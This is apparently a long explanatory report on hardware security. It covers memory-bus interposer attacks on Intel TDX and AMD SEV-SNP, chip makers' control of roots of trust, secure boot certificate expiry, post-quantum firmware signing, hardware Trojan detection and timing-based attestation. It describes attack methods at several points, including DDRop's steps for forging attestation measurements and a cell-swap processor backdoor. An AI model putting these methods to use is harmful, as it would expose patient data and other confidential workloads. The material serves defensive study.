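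Secret Network, a blockchain for private contracts, gives every participating server the same master key and keeps it in SGX enclaves. The researchers watched one server's enclave, recovered the private key it used to receive secrets, and obtained the master key. This exposed the network's confidential data without any forged evidence, so protecting the PCK alone would not have been enough.

They also attacked AMD's Zen 5 processors, which can hide ciphertext from the hypervisor but not from someone tapping the wires. The researchers recovered signing keys from OpenSSL inside a confidential virtual machine, even though its signing code takes the same time whatever the key is, which would have stopped a timing attack like TPM-Fail. They did not obtain the VCEK, which stays inside AMD's secure processor.

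If Intel learns that someone has stolen a PCK, it can revoke that key's certificate. But the server still encrypts its memory the same way, so the thief could use the same equipment to steal the replacement key.

### DDRop: writes that never arrive

DDR5 sends addresses to memory in a new format, which makes Battering RAM's method impractical. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to alter what the processor reads. An interposer makes the memory module discard a write and prevents the processor from detecting this, so the old data stays in place and decrypts normally.

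The parts for DDRop's interposer cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, not counting design work and labour. TEE.fail had to slow the memory down, which a careful owner might notice, but DDRop's interposer runs at full speed. Once the interposer is installed, the attacker does everything else through software. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier attacks only read data from it.

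The attack on TDX goes through the page tables, which translate the addresses a virtual machine uses into locations in physical memory. The hypervisor could redirect a virtual machine's memory if it controlled these tables, so Intel's TDX module manages them and keeps them encrypted. The attacker runs a confidential virtual machine on the server and proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker leaves chosen data in a page of memory, encrypted with the rogue virtual machine's key.
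2. The hypervisor asks the TDX module to turn that page into a new page table.
3. The TDX module writes empty entries to clear the page, but the interposer makes those writes disappear.
4. The processor decrypts the old data and treats it as page table entries.

These entries can point to any location in physical memory, and the method works every time. One useful target is the TDX module's record of the rogue virtual machine's launch measurement. The processor encrypts that record with the same key as the rest of the virtual machine, so the attacker can read and overwrite it.

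Suppose the attacker replaces the rogue virtual machine's measurement with that of the hospital's approved software. When the virtual machine requests evidence, the TDX module reports the false measurement, and Intel's quoting enclave signs it. The measurement matches the one the hospital's verifier is set to accept, so the hospital sends patient records to a virtual machine with a backdoor.

The attacker's other options depend on how the server's owner has configured TDX. Under **logical integrity**, the default, the processor marks which blocks of memory belong to confidential virtual machines. **Cryptographic integrity** adds the 28-bit authentication code described earlier, which depends on the encryption key.

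| What the attacker can do | Logical integrity | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Give a rogue virtual machine another's launch measurement | Yes | Yes |
| Corrupt another virtual machine's memory | Yes | No |
| Turn on another virtual machine's debugging and read its memory | Yes | No |

As with Fabricked, each attempt to turn on debugging has a 50% chance of success. After copying the victim's memory, the hypervisor can restore the original ciphertext, so the victim keeps running and its evidence doesn't change.

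The authentication code stops this because the attacker cannot produce a valid code without the victim's key. It doesn't stop the forged measurement, because everything involved uses the rogue virtual machine's own key, and the old data in the page table still has the correct code from when the processor wrote it. So cryptographic integrity would protect the hospital's virtual machine while it runs, but the hospital still could not tell from the measurement whether it had reached that virtual machine or an impostor.

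DDRop also interferes with SEV-SNP and server versions of SGX, though the researchers forged evidence only for TDX. Unlike TEE.fail, this forgery doesn't reveal a signing key, so the attacker needs access to the tampered server to produce each false report.

### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel and AMD say their products do not promise protection against these attacks. In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel states that the new research does not change its position on interposers. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations and points to a table in its technical paper on SEV-SNP that excludes such attacks. Both companies had responded to Battering RAM in the same way.

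There is a reasonable case for this, because the companies designed server TEEs for data centres with guards and locked doors, and disclosed the limits in their technical documents. Most people who might attack a cloud server never get near it. A TEE still protects the hospital from a criminal who breaks into the hypervisor over the network, and from a remote administrator.

Researchers argue that customers bought confidential computing for protection from the cloud company itself, which has physical access to the servers. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues list technicians and contractors, tampering during delivery, and legal orders as ways for an attacker to reach a server. In *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), Moore, a security specialist, is surprised that the companies say "physical access is somehow out of scope when it's the entire point".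 According to the article, more than a dozen other organisations gave assurances about trusted execution environments (TEEs) that were confusing, misleading or false.

According to Johnson and colleagues at Intel, most owners of cloud hardware would like to tell customers that "you don't have to trust us to not reveal your data". The same paper lists hardware attacks that server SGX does not stop, so a customer who read only that promise would expect more protection than SGX provides.

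The companies do not exclude every physical attack, so "physical attacks are out of scope" is a poor description of the technical limits of their protection. There would be much less reason to encrypt memory if the only adversaries were remote. Wilke, one of the BadRAM researchers, describes encryption as the part of a TEE meant to prevent physical attacks. Intel's encryption, for example, still protects data from someone who steals a memory module, though not from someone who watches the ciphertext change.

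AMD's responses also seem to depend on what it can fix. It released firmware against BadRAM. In December 2025 it began releasing fixes for another attack that needs physical access and could let an attacker run code on the secure processor. It did so although it said the attack was outside SEV-SNP's threat model (AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*). It has no such fix for interposers, because the weakness is in the encryption circuits.

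The companies' position is weakest where the attack affects people who never used the compromised machine. Even if the hospital's servers are well guarded, someone with a similar Intel server at home can steal that server's PCK, forge a report with the hospital's expected measurement, and impersonate the hospital's service. The hospital's verifier therefore also has to check which machine signed the evidence, using a list of permitted chips or an ownership endorsement.

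In its reply to the article, Meta said that extra protections in WhatsApp's system would stop someone from using TEE.fail to impersonate its servers. It did not dispute that an attacker with access to one of those servers could extract secrets from it.

The exclusion removes most of the reason for using a TEE in networks that let anyone contribute a server. Users of these networks don't know who operates each machine, and the operator can open the case at any time. The WireTap researchers advised such networks to stop trusting arbitrary participants. Chuang and colleagues report that, since their disclosure, TEE users seem to have started checking where a machine is or which processor it has.

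### What better hardware would cost

The counters and integrity tree in the original SGX for PCs would have resisted both kinds of memory attack. Johnson and colleagues listed an attack that stops writes from taking effect among the threats this protection could handle. But Intel judged that the tree added too much overhead for servers.

Intel did keep protection against old data on the link between processors in the same server, where it takes much less overhead because the two ends only need to keep track of the messages between them. Memory has to return any of billions of blocks, perhaps hours after the processor wrote them, so protecting it requires a counter for every block and somewhere safe to keep the counters.

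In *Counters and Nonces for Mitigating Ciphertext Side Channels*, Peters, Alich and colleagues (2026) propose a faster way to store the random number or counter that changes the ciphertext on each write. They put it in part of the extra server memory reserved for error-correcting codes. The processor already fetches this memory along with the data, so reading the number or counter takes almost no extra time. They estimate a total slowdown of about 2%, even with added protection against tampering, though the design leaves less space for the error-correcting code.

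This would address the repeated ciphertexts behind WireTap and TEE.fail. It would not by itself stop DDRop, because a discarded write leaves the old data, counter and authentication code in place, and they still match. To detect the discarded write, the processor has to keep an up-to-date record of its own, as it did at the top of SGX's tree.

Chip makers could instead put the memory inside the processor's package, where an interposer cannot easily reach it. De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues consider this and stronger encryption the two principled remedies, but putting memory in the package limits how much a server can have and makes the memory harder to change later. Amir (2026) reports in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD is building tamper protection into the back of some of its chips. Protecting the chip alone would still leave the wires to separate memory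 modules exposed, and an interposer works without touching the chip.

None of these changes can be made to servers already in use. Sakurai thinks waiting for new hardware is unrealistic, and Chuang and colleagues expect interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future.

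## Who controls the root of trust, and how is it replaced when it fails?

The hospital accepts a TDX report because the report's signatures trace back to Intel, and the laptop runs a bootloader because the bootloader's signature traces back to Microsoft. Anyone who controls those companies' private keys can make a fake machine look genuine without tampering with hardware or exploiting a bug.

### Who could vouch for a false machine?

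| Who | What they could sign | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The chip maker's certificate authority | A certificate for an attestation key that exists only in ordinary software | Nothing in the evidence |
| The signer of the chip's security firmware | Firmware that reports a false measurement | An unfamiliar version number, if the firmware has one |
| The PC's maker | A first firmware block that lies about its own hash | Nothing in the event log |
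| The operating system's supplier | A bootloader with a backdoor | Its hash, if the verifier has an independent list |

The operating system's supplier would find it hardest to hide a backdoor. Secure boot would accept a backdoored bootloader from the supplier, but measured boot would record an unfamiliar hash. A company checking its laptops would notice that hash only if it got its reference values from another source.

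Microsoft (2025) explains that Windows PCs come with a Microsoft key exchange key, which lets the company change both of secure boot's lists. Microsoft also signs shim, so most Linux systems depend on it too. According to a forum reply in *Fwupdmgr offers KEK CA updates from 2011 to 2023*, businesses that do not want to trust Microsoft can install a key from Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, and trust Canonical instead.

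A government may be able to compel any of these companies. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order for Apple to write and sign a version of the iPhone's software without the limits on guessing a passcode. The FBI needed Apple because the phone would run only software that Apple had signed. Apple contested the order, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone. That dispute was public, but some countries' laws let the government forbid a company to disclose such an order.

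Governments worry about this too when the companies are foreign. Sardar and colleagues quote a spokesperson for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security as saying that "CC [confidential computing] alone cannot satisfy the requirements for digital sovereignty". They cite this to support their findings on relay attacks, but it concerns a different problem, because a German hospital could fix every flaw in its connection and still depend on an American company's certificates.

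### Why the evidence can't reveal collusion

Suppose Intel creates an attestation key on an ordinary computer and certifies it as if it were inside a genuine processor. The hospital's verifier sees only the messages $m$ that it receives, and applies some test $V$ to them. The false machine can produce exactly the messages that a genuine one would, so for every possible test:

$$\Pr[V(m) = \text{accept} \mid \text{genuine}] = \Pr[V(m) = \text{accept} \mid \text{false}]$$

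A longer key or a better protocol changes $V$ but not the equation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a trusted computer's certificate as one that an attacker has only a negligible chance of forging under standard cryptographic assumptions. Those assumptions rule out forgery by someone without the key, but not by the company that has it.

Who controls the root of trust matters even in systems designed to avoid central authorities. Allen and colleagues report that trusted computing helps construct nearly half of the blocks on the Ethereum blockchain. Ethereum's users depend on a few chip makers for the security of that step.

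Information from outside the exchange can help. A chip maker could publish every certificate it issues, which would put any surplus certificates on record, but someone would need to know how many chips the maker had produced to detect the surplus. The hospital could also split its decryption key between an Intel server and an AMD server, so that neither maker alone could obtain the whole key. However, both companies are American, so one government could approach both. Otherwise, someone has to examine the chip itself, which the next chapter covers.

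### Whom does attestation serve?

Critics of trusted computing had a more basic objection than the risk that a company might abuse its keys. Even if every signature is honest, attestation lets other people find out what software someone runs and refuse to deal with them if they dislike it.

Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, objected in *Can You Trust Your Computer?* that the chip keeps its keys secret from the computer's owner, and he called trusted computing "treacherous computing". Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, focused on competition in his *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*. A word processor could encrypt documents so that only approved programs could open them, and a customer who switched to a rival product would lose access to years of work.

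Seth Schoen's *Trusted Computing: Promise and Risk*, published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in 2003, approved of much of the technology, including sealed storage, and objected mainly to remote attestation. As a compromise, Schoen proposed an "owner override", which would let someone physically present at the computer make the chip sign a description of the owner's choosing, whatever software was running. Malware could not use the override because it required a physical action, such as pressing a button on the case. An employer could still check its laptops, because it owned them and could withhold the override from its staff.

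Defenders of attestation reply that evidence an owner can falsify is useless to the other party. A bank, for example, learns nothing from a report that a phone is running approved software if it knows that any customer can make an infected phone send the same report. Fraudsters can also persuade owners to falsify the report.

Whether Schoen's proposal is suitable depends on who owns the machine and who stands to lose. It works well for a laptop whose owner mainly wants to detect tampering. It would defeat the purpose of confidential computing, where the cloud company owns the server and the hospital renting it wants evidence because that company might lie.

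This dispute affects Android phones, where a banking app can ask Google's Play Integrity service whether the phone is acceptable. The phone's hardware signs a statement about how the phone booted, and Google returns a verdict to the bank. GrapheneOS, a version of Android with added security protections, fails the usual device check because Google has not certified it. A phone with certified software can pass that check even if it is years behind on security updates, although Google also offers a stricter verdict that requires recent ones.

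GrapheneOS's developers point out that Android's hardware attestation already identifies the key that verified the operating system. A bank could add the GrapheneOS key to its list, and the phone would pass with an accurate attestation, so the developers do not ask for an override. This seems a better remedy than Schoen's where the other party has something to protect, but the bank can still refuse. Most banks would find it easier to accept Google's list than to maintain their own, so in practice Google decides which versions of Android are good enough, while also supplying the main one.

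### Four companies and one repair

When a root of trust fails, a complete repair has four steps, often in different hands:

1. **The chip maker** writes corrected firmware.
2. **The computer's maker** builds it into an update for each model, and the machine's owner installs it.
3. **The chip maker** raises the security version number, so that the machine derives a new key, and issues a certificate for that key.
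4. **Every verifier** stops accepting the old version.

Nobody can force a verifier to take the fourth step, and a verifier that takes it too early rejects uncompromised machines that have not yet received an update. Recovering from some failures takes fewer steps. After PKfail, a PC's maker could replace the leaked platform key on its own, but owners of chips with the ROCA flaw had to replace their own keys as well as the firmware.

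### The 2011 certificates expire

In 2026 the PC industry had to replace part of its root of trust on a schedule it had known about for 15 years. Nobody had stolen a key. Microsoft's original secure boot certificates had simply reached the end of their planned life, and Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026) describes replacing ageing keys as normal maintenance. Microsoft gives these dates:

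| 2011 certificate | Expired | What it approves | Replaced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA | 24 June 2026 | Changes to the allowed and revocation lists | One 2023 certificate |
| Microsoft UEFI CA | 27 June 2026 | Other companies' bootloaders, and drivers on plug-in cards | Two 2023 certificates, one for each purpose |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA | 19 October 2026 | The Windows bootloader | One 2023 certificate |

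Splitting the middle certificate in two lets an owner trust a graphics card's driver without also trusting every Linux bootloader Microsoft has signed.

PCs kept working after each of these dates. Canonical's *Microsoft UEFI CA rotation* explains that the firmware ignores expiry dates when it checks a signature, so a bootloader signed under a 2011 certificate still runs. However, Microsoft now signs new bootloaders and revocation lists only under the 2023 certificates, so a PC without those certificates can still start its old software but can't run the new bootloaders or apply the new revocation lists.

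Windows had to install **the replacement certificates** before the new bootloader, because the firmware would refuse a bootloader whose certificate it didn't yet have. Microsoft's *Secure Boot Certificate updates* describes a task that runs every 12 hours and makes the changes in this order.

Microsoft could authorise additions to the allowed list with its own key exchange key, so one file worked for every PC. Replacing that key's expiring certificate required a signature from the platform key, and each PC maker has its own, so manufacturers across the industry had to sign the replacement. *UEFI Secure Boot Certificates*, a guide from fwupd, the project that delivers firmware updates to Linux machines, therefore distinguishes a generic update for the list from separate key updates for each manufacturer.

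Microsoft had included the new certificates in Windows updates since May 2025, but Windows did not apply them automatically at first, according to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* (2025). As the rollout widened, WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026) reported on 11 July 2026 that Microsoft had suspended it on certain PCs because faults in their firmware could stop them from starting. Owners of these PCs had to wait for a fix from the motherboard's maker. Two days later, Collins (2026) reported in *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* that some older PCs that no longer get updates from their maker might never be able to install the certificates.

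A Microsoft employee told customers in March that old PCs could accept the new certificates, even without their maker's support, as long as the firmware handled the update properly. On other machines the firmware rejected the new key exchange key, and only new firmware could fix that.

Canonical paused part of its rollout because of faults that affected, among others, PCs with both Linux and a BitLocker-encrypted copy of Windows. It completed the rollout on 23 June. Even a successful update can bring up BitLocker's recovery screen, because the update changes PCR 7.

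If the owner resets the firmware to its factory settings after a successful update, and those settings contain only the 2011 certificates, the firmware will reject the new Windows bootloader. Microsoft tells owners to restore the missing certificate from a specially prepared USB drive.

**PCs without the new certificates**, including those running unsupported versions of Windows, lose protection gradually. *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (Maldonado, 2026) reported on 24 October, five days after the last expiry, that these PCs still started but no longer received fixes for the start-up process. Microsoft (2026) says that secure boot on these PCs still blocks known threats but may not block bootloaders whose flaws are discovered later, the kind that the BlackLotus malware used.

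Owners can still install the new certificates after the old ones have expired, because the firmware will accept them. But Canonical warned that Ubuntu updates from late 2026 onwards would require the 2023 certificate, and that a machine without it might become unable to install any updates.

### Replaced but not retired

The fourth step of the repair has mostly not happened. A fully updated PC usually accepts both generations of certificate, so an attacker can still install an old, flawed bootloader with a valid 2011 signature. TU Wien, a university in Vienna, warns its staff that the new certificates alone therefore do not close the hole Microsoft began to fix in May 2023. The PC's revocation list must also block the old bootloaders.

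Blocking the whole 2011 generation would be simpler, but it would disable existing installation discs and recovery drives, and every PC that had missed the update. Canonical does not expect such a block, and asks PC makers to keep including the old certificates until at least 2028. But according to fwupd, at least one large manufacturer planned to leave the expired certificate off new machines, which would then be unable to start from older Linux installation discs.

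A company that uses remote attestation can be stricter with its own laptops. The event log lists the certificates measured into PCR 7, so the company's server could refuse any laptop that has not installed the new certificates or has not blocked the old bootloaders.

When Canonical prepared the firmware settings for the virtual machines it supplies, it deliberately destroyed the private half of the platform key so that nobody could misuse it. This also meant that nobody could authorise a new key exchange key. Canonical therefore changed the virtual firmware to write the new certificates into its own storage at the next start, without a signature from the platform key. Whoever writes the firmware can thus overrule the platform key, which had seemed to be the top of the hierarchy.

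Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026) says that certificates PCs use to recognise Microsoft's update servers expire on 17 May and 19 June 2027. Most PCs will get replacements through ordinary monthly updates. A PC that misses them could lose its connection to the update service and be unable to download them.

### Keys and algorithms fixed in silicon

Those certificates were in rewritable storage, but many roots of trust have a key's hash in fuses, or the code that checks signatures in read-only memory. The designer therefore has to choose an algorithm that will stay secure for as long as anyone uses the chip. Some designs store several key hashes, each with a fuse that disables it, so the maker can retire a stolen key, but spare keys don't help if the algorithm itself fails.

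Most roots of trust use RSA or elliptic-curve signatures. A large enough quantum computer could calculate either kind of private key from the public key, which chip makers publish for verifiers to use. Anyone with such a computer could certify false machines, as the maker can, or sign malicious firmware.

D'Onghia and Lioy cite a rule known as Mosca's inequality for judging how urgent this is. There is a problem if

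$$x + y > z$$

where $x$ is how long a system must stay secure, $y$ is how long it takes to move to new algorithms, and $z$ is the time until a suitable quantum computer exists. Suppose a manufacturer needs four years to design and ship a chip with a new algorithm, and its customers use each chip for 12. A quantum computer that arrives within 16 years will then catch some old chips still in service. The US National Security Agency has made firmware signing a priority for this reason.

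The replacement algorithms need more space. An elliptic-curve signature typically takes 64 bytes. D'Onghia and Lioy give these sizes for the alternatives:

| Algorithm | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | What its security depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA | 1,312–2,592 | 2,420–4,627 | Lattice problems |
| FN-DSA | 897–1,793 | 666–1,280 | Lattice problems |
| SLH-DSA | 32–64 | 7,856–49,856 | Hash functions |
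| LMS and XMSS | 32–64 | 2,500–12,000 | Hash functions |

Lattice problems involve finding particular points in a grid with hundreds of dimensions. Researchers have studied them for less time than hash functions, so D'Onghia and Lioy prefer hash-based signatures for secure boot, where a mistake may be permanent.

Each LMS or XMSS private key contains a limited number of one-time keys, and using one of them twice can let an attacker forge signatures. In secure boot, the company that signs the firmware can keep careful records of which keys it has used, and the chip only has to verify the signature. In attestation, the TPM does the signing, so it would have to track used keys through every power failure and might eventually run out. D'Onghia and Lioy favour FN-DSA for attestation because it is fast and has small signatures, but it needs floating-point arithmetic that many cheap chips lack.

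Products have followed the same division, adopting post-quantum signatures for firmware checks before attestation. Infineon's SLB 9672, a TPM launched in 2022, uses XMSS to check updates to its own firmware but still signs quotes with RSA or elliptic curves. OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust backed by Google, supports SLH-DSA for secure boot. The second version of Caliptra, a design for data-centre chips from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, adds ML-DSA for attestation as well. The TPM specification gained post-quantum algorithms in March 2026, but this doesn't help the TPMs already in laptops.

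On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name any algorithm, but said that the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. Both companies brought their own switch to those standards forward to the first half of 2027.

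Owners of existing machines can't always make such a switch. A firmware TPM might gain a new algorithm through an update, but the processor checks that update with the old one. The maker also has to certify the TPM's new key, and it usually uses the old endorsement key to confirm that the new key is inside a genuine chip. Both steps have to happen before an attacker can break the old algorithm, because after that, forged updates and certification requests would pass the same checks as genuine ones.

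## Can a machine be checked without taking the chip maker's word?

The evidence described so far traces back to a key that a chip maker certified, so it cannot show whether the maker is lying. A tester can instead examine the chip and compare it with a public design. A tester can also ignore the chip's keys and give the machine a computation that it can finish by a deadline only if its memory holds nothing except what the tester put there.

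### Open designs

Most TPM makers keep their designs secret. The OpenTitan and Caliptra projects publish the code that describes their circuits, so outsiders can search it for mistakes and backdoors. OpenTitan includes the design of a complete security chip. Caliptra is a block that chip makers build into a larger processor, and the rest of that processor's design usually stays secret.

A published design doesn't show what a factory made from it. Software turns the design's code into a layout, a file with the position of every transistor and wire. Most chip designers have no factory, so they send the layout to another company. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, point out that one dishonest employee at that company, or someone who intercepts the file, could swap a few components and let the production line make the altered chip as usual.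 Engineers call this kind of malicious change a hardware Trojan. A reproducible build lets anyone check a software binary against its source by comparing hashes, but a finished chip has no hash to compare.

The label on the outside doesn't reliably identify the chip inside either. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, describes a survey of microSD cards that all carried the same brand and capacity. Dissolving the plastic in acid revealed very different chips.

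Huang, a hardware engineer, later helped to design the Baochip, a security chip that buyers could inspect. According to *Baochip-1x*, a post on his blog, bunnie studios, the code for every part that computes on data is public. The closed parts include the USB interface, the voltage regulators and the framework that carries data between components. Huang compares them to wires, because whatever goes in should come out unchanged, but concedes that nobody can completely rule out a backdoor in them. The silicon also contains a proprietary Arm processor, which is meant for another company's version of the chip and is switched off in the Baochip.

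Huang also explains why open security chips are rare. Evaluators give a chip a better score if its flaws are harder to find, so publishing the source can lower the score. Banks and governments buy certified chips, which gives makers a reason to keep their designs secret.

### Looking through the back of a chip

Laboratories can photograph individual transistors. But an electron microscope images only the surface, so the operator has to strip away part of the chip, which destroys it. One X-ray method leaves the chip intact but needs a light source the size of a building. The owner would have to send the chip there and back, and someone could replace it on the way.

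Huang wanted a method that works on a chip already soldered into a finished product. IRIS, which stands for "Infra-Red, In-Situ", relies on the fact that silicon blocks visible light but becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths between 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres. An ordinary camera sensor can still detect some of that light. The procedure is simple:

1. Remove the filter that blocks infrared light from a digital camera.
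2. Shine an infrared lamp at the back of the chip, which faces up once the chip is on its circuit board.
3. Photograph the light that passes through the silicon and reflects off the lowest layer of metal wiring.

Huang's *Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, from bunnie studios, shows how to modify a $180 camera to photograph a chip's silicon in infrared. The picture is about 100 times dimmer than one in visible light, so the exposure takes several seconds. The method works only if the chip's package leaves the back of the silicon bare, as it does in many phone chips.

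| Part of the chip | What infrared shows |
|---|---|
| Memory blocks, processor cores, connection pads | How many there are, and where |
| The inside of a memory block, or a region of logic | Approximate size |
| Single gates and wires in a modern chip | Nothing distinct |

A gate is a circuit that performs one logical operation, such as "and". Engineers name each generation of chips by a length in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means smaller transistors. In a 28 nm chip, a gate is about 0.8 micrometres tall, while each pixel in one of Huang's pictures covered 1.67 micrometres.

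Huang has since built a machine that photographs a whole chip in minutes. bunnie studios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* reports that the machine has a reasonable chance of counting every gate on a 130 nm chip. At 22 nm, it can show that a chip has no more extra gates than roughly a couple of dozen flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit) would need.

Self-tests can check circuitry that is too small to see. Most chips contain a scan chain, an extra path that links their flip-flops in a row. The tester shifts in a pattern of bits, lets the gates between the flip-flops process it, and shifts out the result, which will be wrong if a connection is wrong. Factories use scan chains to find manufacturing defects, but they don't stop a deliberate attacker, who can add a circuit that detects the test and outputs the expected results.

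That circuit needs gates of its own, and infrared imaging would reveal it if it had too many. Huang therefore proposes self-tests whose answers depend on many stored bits, so that a circuit able to fake them would be large enough to see. The combination is promising but unproven, because Huang does not yet have a mathematical limit on how much logic an attacker could hide from a given test. Chip makers also keep their test patterns secret and often disable the scan chain before selling the chip.

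Infrared is more convincing for finding hidden memory. A dishonest designer could add a few kilobytes that respond only after a secret sequence of commands, and software that searched every address would miss them. Huang's *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (bunnie studios, 2026) explains that every memory block needs supporting circuits large enough to see, even with a cheap camera. Extra columns in an existing block would also be visible. Someone who could customise the factory's memory design might still add an extra row undetected, so Huang estimates that a few dozen bytes could remain hidden. That is enough for a copy of a cryptographic key, though the attacker would also have to hide the circuits that use it.

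Engineers control how a transistor behaves by adding small amounts of other elements to the silicon, a process called doping. An attacker can insert a Trojan by changing only the doping. This leaves every wire and outline where it was, so neither infrared nor ordinary electron microscopy reveals the change.

### How many Trojans does a microscope find?

Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested inspection with an electron microscope on four chips, each from a different generation. One team made ten changes to each chip's design file, because it could not alter the finished chips (Ruhr University Bochum, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, 2023). Another team, without knowing what or where the changes were, then looked for places where the chip differed from the file.

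The changes were to standard cells, which are ready-made groups of transistors that each do a simple job. In some places, the altered file showed an empty filler cell where the chip had a working one, which imitated an attacker adding a cell. In other places, the file showed a different cell from the one in the chip.

| Generation | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms |
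|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

Puschner and colleagues found 37 of the 40 changes. They also got 517 false alarms, which a person could check by eye. Dust or debris caused 161 of these. Imaging each chip took 23 to 53 hours, and the comparison took another two to five.

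These results suggest that carelessly designed Trojans are easy to find, at least in older generations of chips. But the first team chose its changes at random, and a real attacker would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues counted such cells in the same pictures. They compared the positions of the bright dots where wires connect to the transistors, averaging up to 50 examples of each cell to remove noise. With this improved method, they found all 40 of the original changes. They also found pairs of cells with identical dot patterns but different functions: five pairs in the 28 nm chip and one each in the 40 nm and 90 nm chips. In the 65 nm chip, the closest pair had nearly identical patterns.

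Many of these pairs do opposite jobs. For example, a buffer passes a signal on unchanged, while an inverter swaps 1s and 0s. Dorschel and colleagues used such pairs to design a backdoor for Ibex, the open-source processor core that OpenTitan also uses. Swapping two cells in a 28 nm version, or three in a 65 nm version, made the processor treat every program as having the highest privileges, so any program could read secrets meant only for the operating system. The researchers simulated the altered processor but did not manufacture it.

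Designers can defend against this attack by leaving the lookalike cells out of security chips, with little effect on the chip's size or speed. They have also tried to produce layouts with no room for a Trojan. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams totaling 23 designers hardened layouts for 7 nm chips, while three experts tried to insert Trojans. Even the best layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

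Both microscope studies rely on the original layout being free of backdoors. Their methods could detect tampering by the factory, but a dishonest chip maker would put the backdoor in the layout, and the chip would match it. Inspection therefore helps against a dishonest maker only if outsiders can also examine the design. It also destroys each chip examined, so the buyer has to assume that the remaining chips are like the sample.

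### Checking a compiler with another compiler

Thompson's compiler posed the same problem in software, because its binary contained a backdoor that was absent from its source. David A. Wheeler's remedy, **diverse double-compiling**, uses a second compiler that somebody else wrote.

Suppose the suspect binary is $A$, its published source is $s$, and the second compiler is $T$. Writing $T(s)$ for the program that $T$ produces from $s$, the tester does this:

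$$B = T(s), \qquad C = B(s), \qquad \text{then checks whether } C = A$$

The first result, $B$, will not match $A$ byte for byte, because different compilers translate the same source differently. But $B$ should behave as the source specifies, and so should $A$ if nobody has tampered with it. Both should therefore produce the same output when they compile that source. An untampered $A$ reproduces itself when it compiles its own source, so $C$, the output from $B$, should be identical to $A$.

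If $A$ contains Thompson's trap, the comparison finds a mismatch. The trap is in $A$ but not in the source, and $T$ does not insert it, so it is missing from $B$ and $C$. $T$ can be slow or have other flaws, as long as it compiles $s$ correctly and doesn't contain the same trap. The method also requires a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input.

As with a reproducible build, a match doesn't show that the source code is trustworthy. Once one person has checked a compiler this way, others can rely on the result if their copy has the same hash. Checking one chip doesn't verify the others, because a factory or courier could have altered any of them individually.

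### Timing a machine without trusting its keys

The other approach leaves the chip's construction alone and looks for malware, including in places that start-up measurements miss, such as the firmware of a network card or disk controller. It uses no secret key, so there is no key to steal and no manufacturer has to vouch for anything.

SWATT (2004) and Pioneer (2005) were early systems of this kind. In SWATT, a tester sends a small device a random number. The device uses the number to read its own memory in an unpredictable order and combines what it reads into a checksum. The tester knows what the memory should contain, so it can calculate what the checksum should be.

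Malware in that memory could keep a copy of the original contents elsewhere and read from the copy when necessary. But before every read, it would have to check whether the address fell in the altered part. This check adds an instruction or two to a loop that runs many times, so the right answer arrives late. Pioneer applied the same principle to ordinary PCs.

Attackers found several ways around such tests:

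- **Compression.** Malware can compress the device's genuine program to make room for itself, then unpack it piece by piece during the test.
- **A helper.** The device can pass the question to a faster computer and return that computer's answer.
- **Spare time.** Real timings vary a little, so testers allow some slack. Gligor and Woo (2019), in *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally*, cite margins of 0.2% to 2.6%, which malware can use for its own instructions.
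- **A delayed interrupt.** Before the test, malware can schedule an interrupt that hands it control just after the correct answer goes out.

Two of SWATT's designers published a rebuttal to one set of attacks. The underlying problem was that nobody had proved the checksum program was the fastest possible. An attacker who could write a faster one could use the time saved to hide malware.

### Gligor and Woo's test

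Gligor and Woo chose a computation for which they could prove how much time and memory it needs. They call the result unconditional because it relies on no secrets or trusted chips and sets no limit on the attacker's computing power. Even a quantum computer in the attacker's hands would not help the malware. The test goes as follows:

1. **Fill the memory.** The tester asks the machine to load a short test program and to fill all remaining memory with content that the tester chose. The machine may be infected, so it may not fully obey.
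2. **Send a challenge.** The tester sends a few random numbers. The program loads them into the processor's general-purpose registers, the small stores that hold the data it is working on, until none is free.
3. **Compute.** The program calculates one number from the random challenge, the whole memory and the processor's settings.
4. **Check the answer and the time.** The tester accepts only the correct number, returned at exactly the expected moment.
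5. **Test every device together.** The network card, the disk controller and any other part with its own processor and memory must pass the same kind of test at the same time.

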